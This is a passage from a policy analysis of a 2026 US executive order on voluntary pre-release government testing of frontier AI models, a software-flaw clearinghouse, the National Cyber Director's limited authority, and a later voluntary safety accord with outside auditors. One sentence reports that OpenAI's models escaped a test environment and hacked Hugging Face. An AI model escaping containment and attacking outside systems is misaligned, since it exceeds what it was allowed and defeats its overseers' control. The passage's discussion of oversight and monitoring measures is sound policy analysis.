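| Who designs the tests and the review process | Treasury, the NSA and CISA, within 60 days | Same |
| Government access before other trusted partners receive the model | Up to 90 days | Up to 30 days |
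| Whether companies must take part | No; the text does not authorise compulsory licensing | Same |
| Clearinghouse for software flaws | Treasury forms it within 30 days | Same |
| Commerce Department | The agencies consult NIST's director | The agencies consult the Commerce Secretary, through NIST's director |

The shorter access period is the only large change. By Sacks's figures, 30 days is between a ninth and a sixth of the American lead.

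Bessent told the Senate Finance Committee on 3 June that the order differed from the draft only in cutting the deadline for creating the clearinghouse from 90 days to 30. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, called the order "watered-down" and said the draft he had seen was "stronger than strictly voluntary". FedScoop's *Treasury’s Bessent backs Trump’s AI order, voluntary cyber callout* (2026) reported the exchange. Neither description fits the leaked draft, which already gave Treasury 30 days to create the clearinghouse and made participation voluntary. Bessent may have confused the two periods, and Warner may have seen an earlier version.

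Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* credits Sacks with securing the 30-day limit and the voluntary framework, and says he and a White House economic official pushed for the language against licensing. If so, Sacks had secured all of these except the 30-day limit before the May draft leaked.

Under the signed order, a developer can ask whether an unreleased model is a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability. If the model qualifies, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and can work with officials to choose those partners. The partners, such as companies that run critical infrastructure, could then find and fix flaws before the general release. The public may therefore wait longer than 30 days, although Associated Press' *Trump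 killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (2026) describes the period as the month before public release.

The order does not settle what happens if the government finds a serious danger or runs out of time. The Brennan Center concludes that a developer could apparently release the model anyway, although it might fear retaliation.

It is also unclear from the order's text who does the everyday testing. According to Kahn, Commerce and the intelligence agencies competed for that job in May. In October, Curi (2026) reported in *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* that the reviews took place under Commerce and had already covered top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The order itself only required others to consult Commerce.

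Most of the order deals with attacks that use AI. Its clearest provision on AI security in the narrow sense requires suitable protection for models while the government has access to them, including against theft and disloyal insiders. Each agency with access to an unreleased model is another place from which someone might leak or steal it.

The clearinghouse brings companies and agencies together to find software flaws and distribute the fixes. It resembles the information-sharing centre the White House proposed in 2025, but that centre would have been under DHS. When a congressman asked why CISA was not in charge, Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin replied that the biggest AI threats involved financial gain and that Treasury and CISA would work together. His answer explains why Treasury should take part, but is less convincing as a reason for it to lead, since hospitals and water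 companies also need to fix their software.

### Does ONCD need more authority?

The order mentions the National Cyber Director five times, always as someone other officials consult or coordinate with. Cairncross had the same role in the May draft, so the final negotiations did not reduce it. The Daily Signal had expected his office to write the vetting framework, but both the draft and the final order assigned that work to Treasury, the NSA and CISA.

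Frazier argues that ONCD is too weak for its job. The White House had a cybersecurity coordinator until Trump's first administration abolished the post in 2018. Congress created ONCD to restore that function permanently, but gave its director "few authorities", according to John Costello and Mark Montgomery, whom Frazier quotes. The director's influence depends mostly on having the president's confidence. The office has 85 full-time employees, and Trump proposed cutting its budget by $3 million.

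Frazier proposes more money for technical staff and a law giving the National Cyber Director authority over agencies' cyber spending. The law would also give the director responsibility for cyber strategy, similar to the "primary responsibility" for trade policy that the US trade representative has by law.

The dispute supports part of this argument. Cairncross had the title of coordinator, yet Treasury led the response to Mythos and received the clearinghouse. But Bessent had no formal responsibility for testing AI models either, and Sacks, who had left his White House job, had more effect on the May decision than either of them. A law could not have made Trump consult Cairncross before cancelling a signing. Frazier's proposals would probably help more with carrying out policy than with making it. An official with a say over agencies' cyber budgets can press them to meet deadlines, but access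 to the president mattered most in making policy.

The office's weakness is also hard to separate from the doubts about its director. A director with more technical experience might have led the response to Mythos under the same law, or might also have lost that role to Treasury.

### From the June order to the September accord

The agencies' 60 days to design the review process ended on 1 August. Three days later the White House met OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft and some smaller companies to go over the draft. It planned to show the details only to companies that might take part, according to Fortune's *White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Smaller developers objected to the secrecy, according to the title of Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (2026). Keeping the tests secret has a clear purpose,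 since a published test of hacking ability could help attackers, but there is less reason to hide the rules for taking part.

At Black Hat the same week, Andersen cited the clearinghouse, by then named Gold Eagle, as an example of the order at work. In July, OpenAI's models had escaped a test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face, increasing calls for stronger government action.

Trump responded with another voluntary agreement, an accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight that he signed on 29 September with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The June order lets government reviewers examine a model's hacking ability before release if the company agrees. Under the accord, the companies monitor their own models and hire outside auditors.

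Trump chose the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, rather than Cairncross, to lead the task force that followed (Ruberry, 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). The group adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force had asked the President's Council of Advisers on Science and Technology to assess AI risks, including those to cybersecurity and critical infrastructure. Sacks had joined that council after leaving the White House.

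The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed to some at a meeting with the task force on 3 December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, each will have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

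The controls are meant to stop models from entering computer systems "in unexpected ways", according to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, and other officials believe audits and reports to boards create legal risks under securities law that can rival ordinary government oversight. But securities law mainly punishes companies for misleading investors, so a company that honestly disclosed weak controls might face little penalty. The pledges remain voluntary, and the companies have set no deadline for the auditors to finish.
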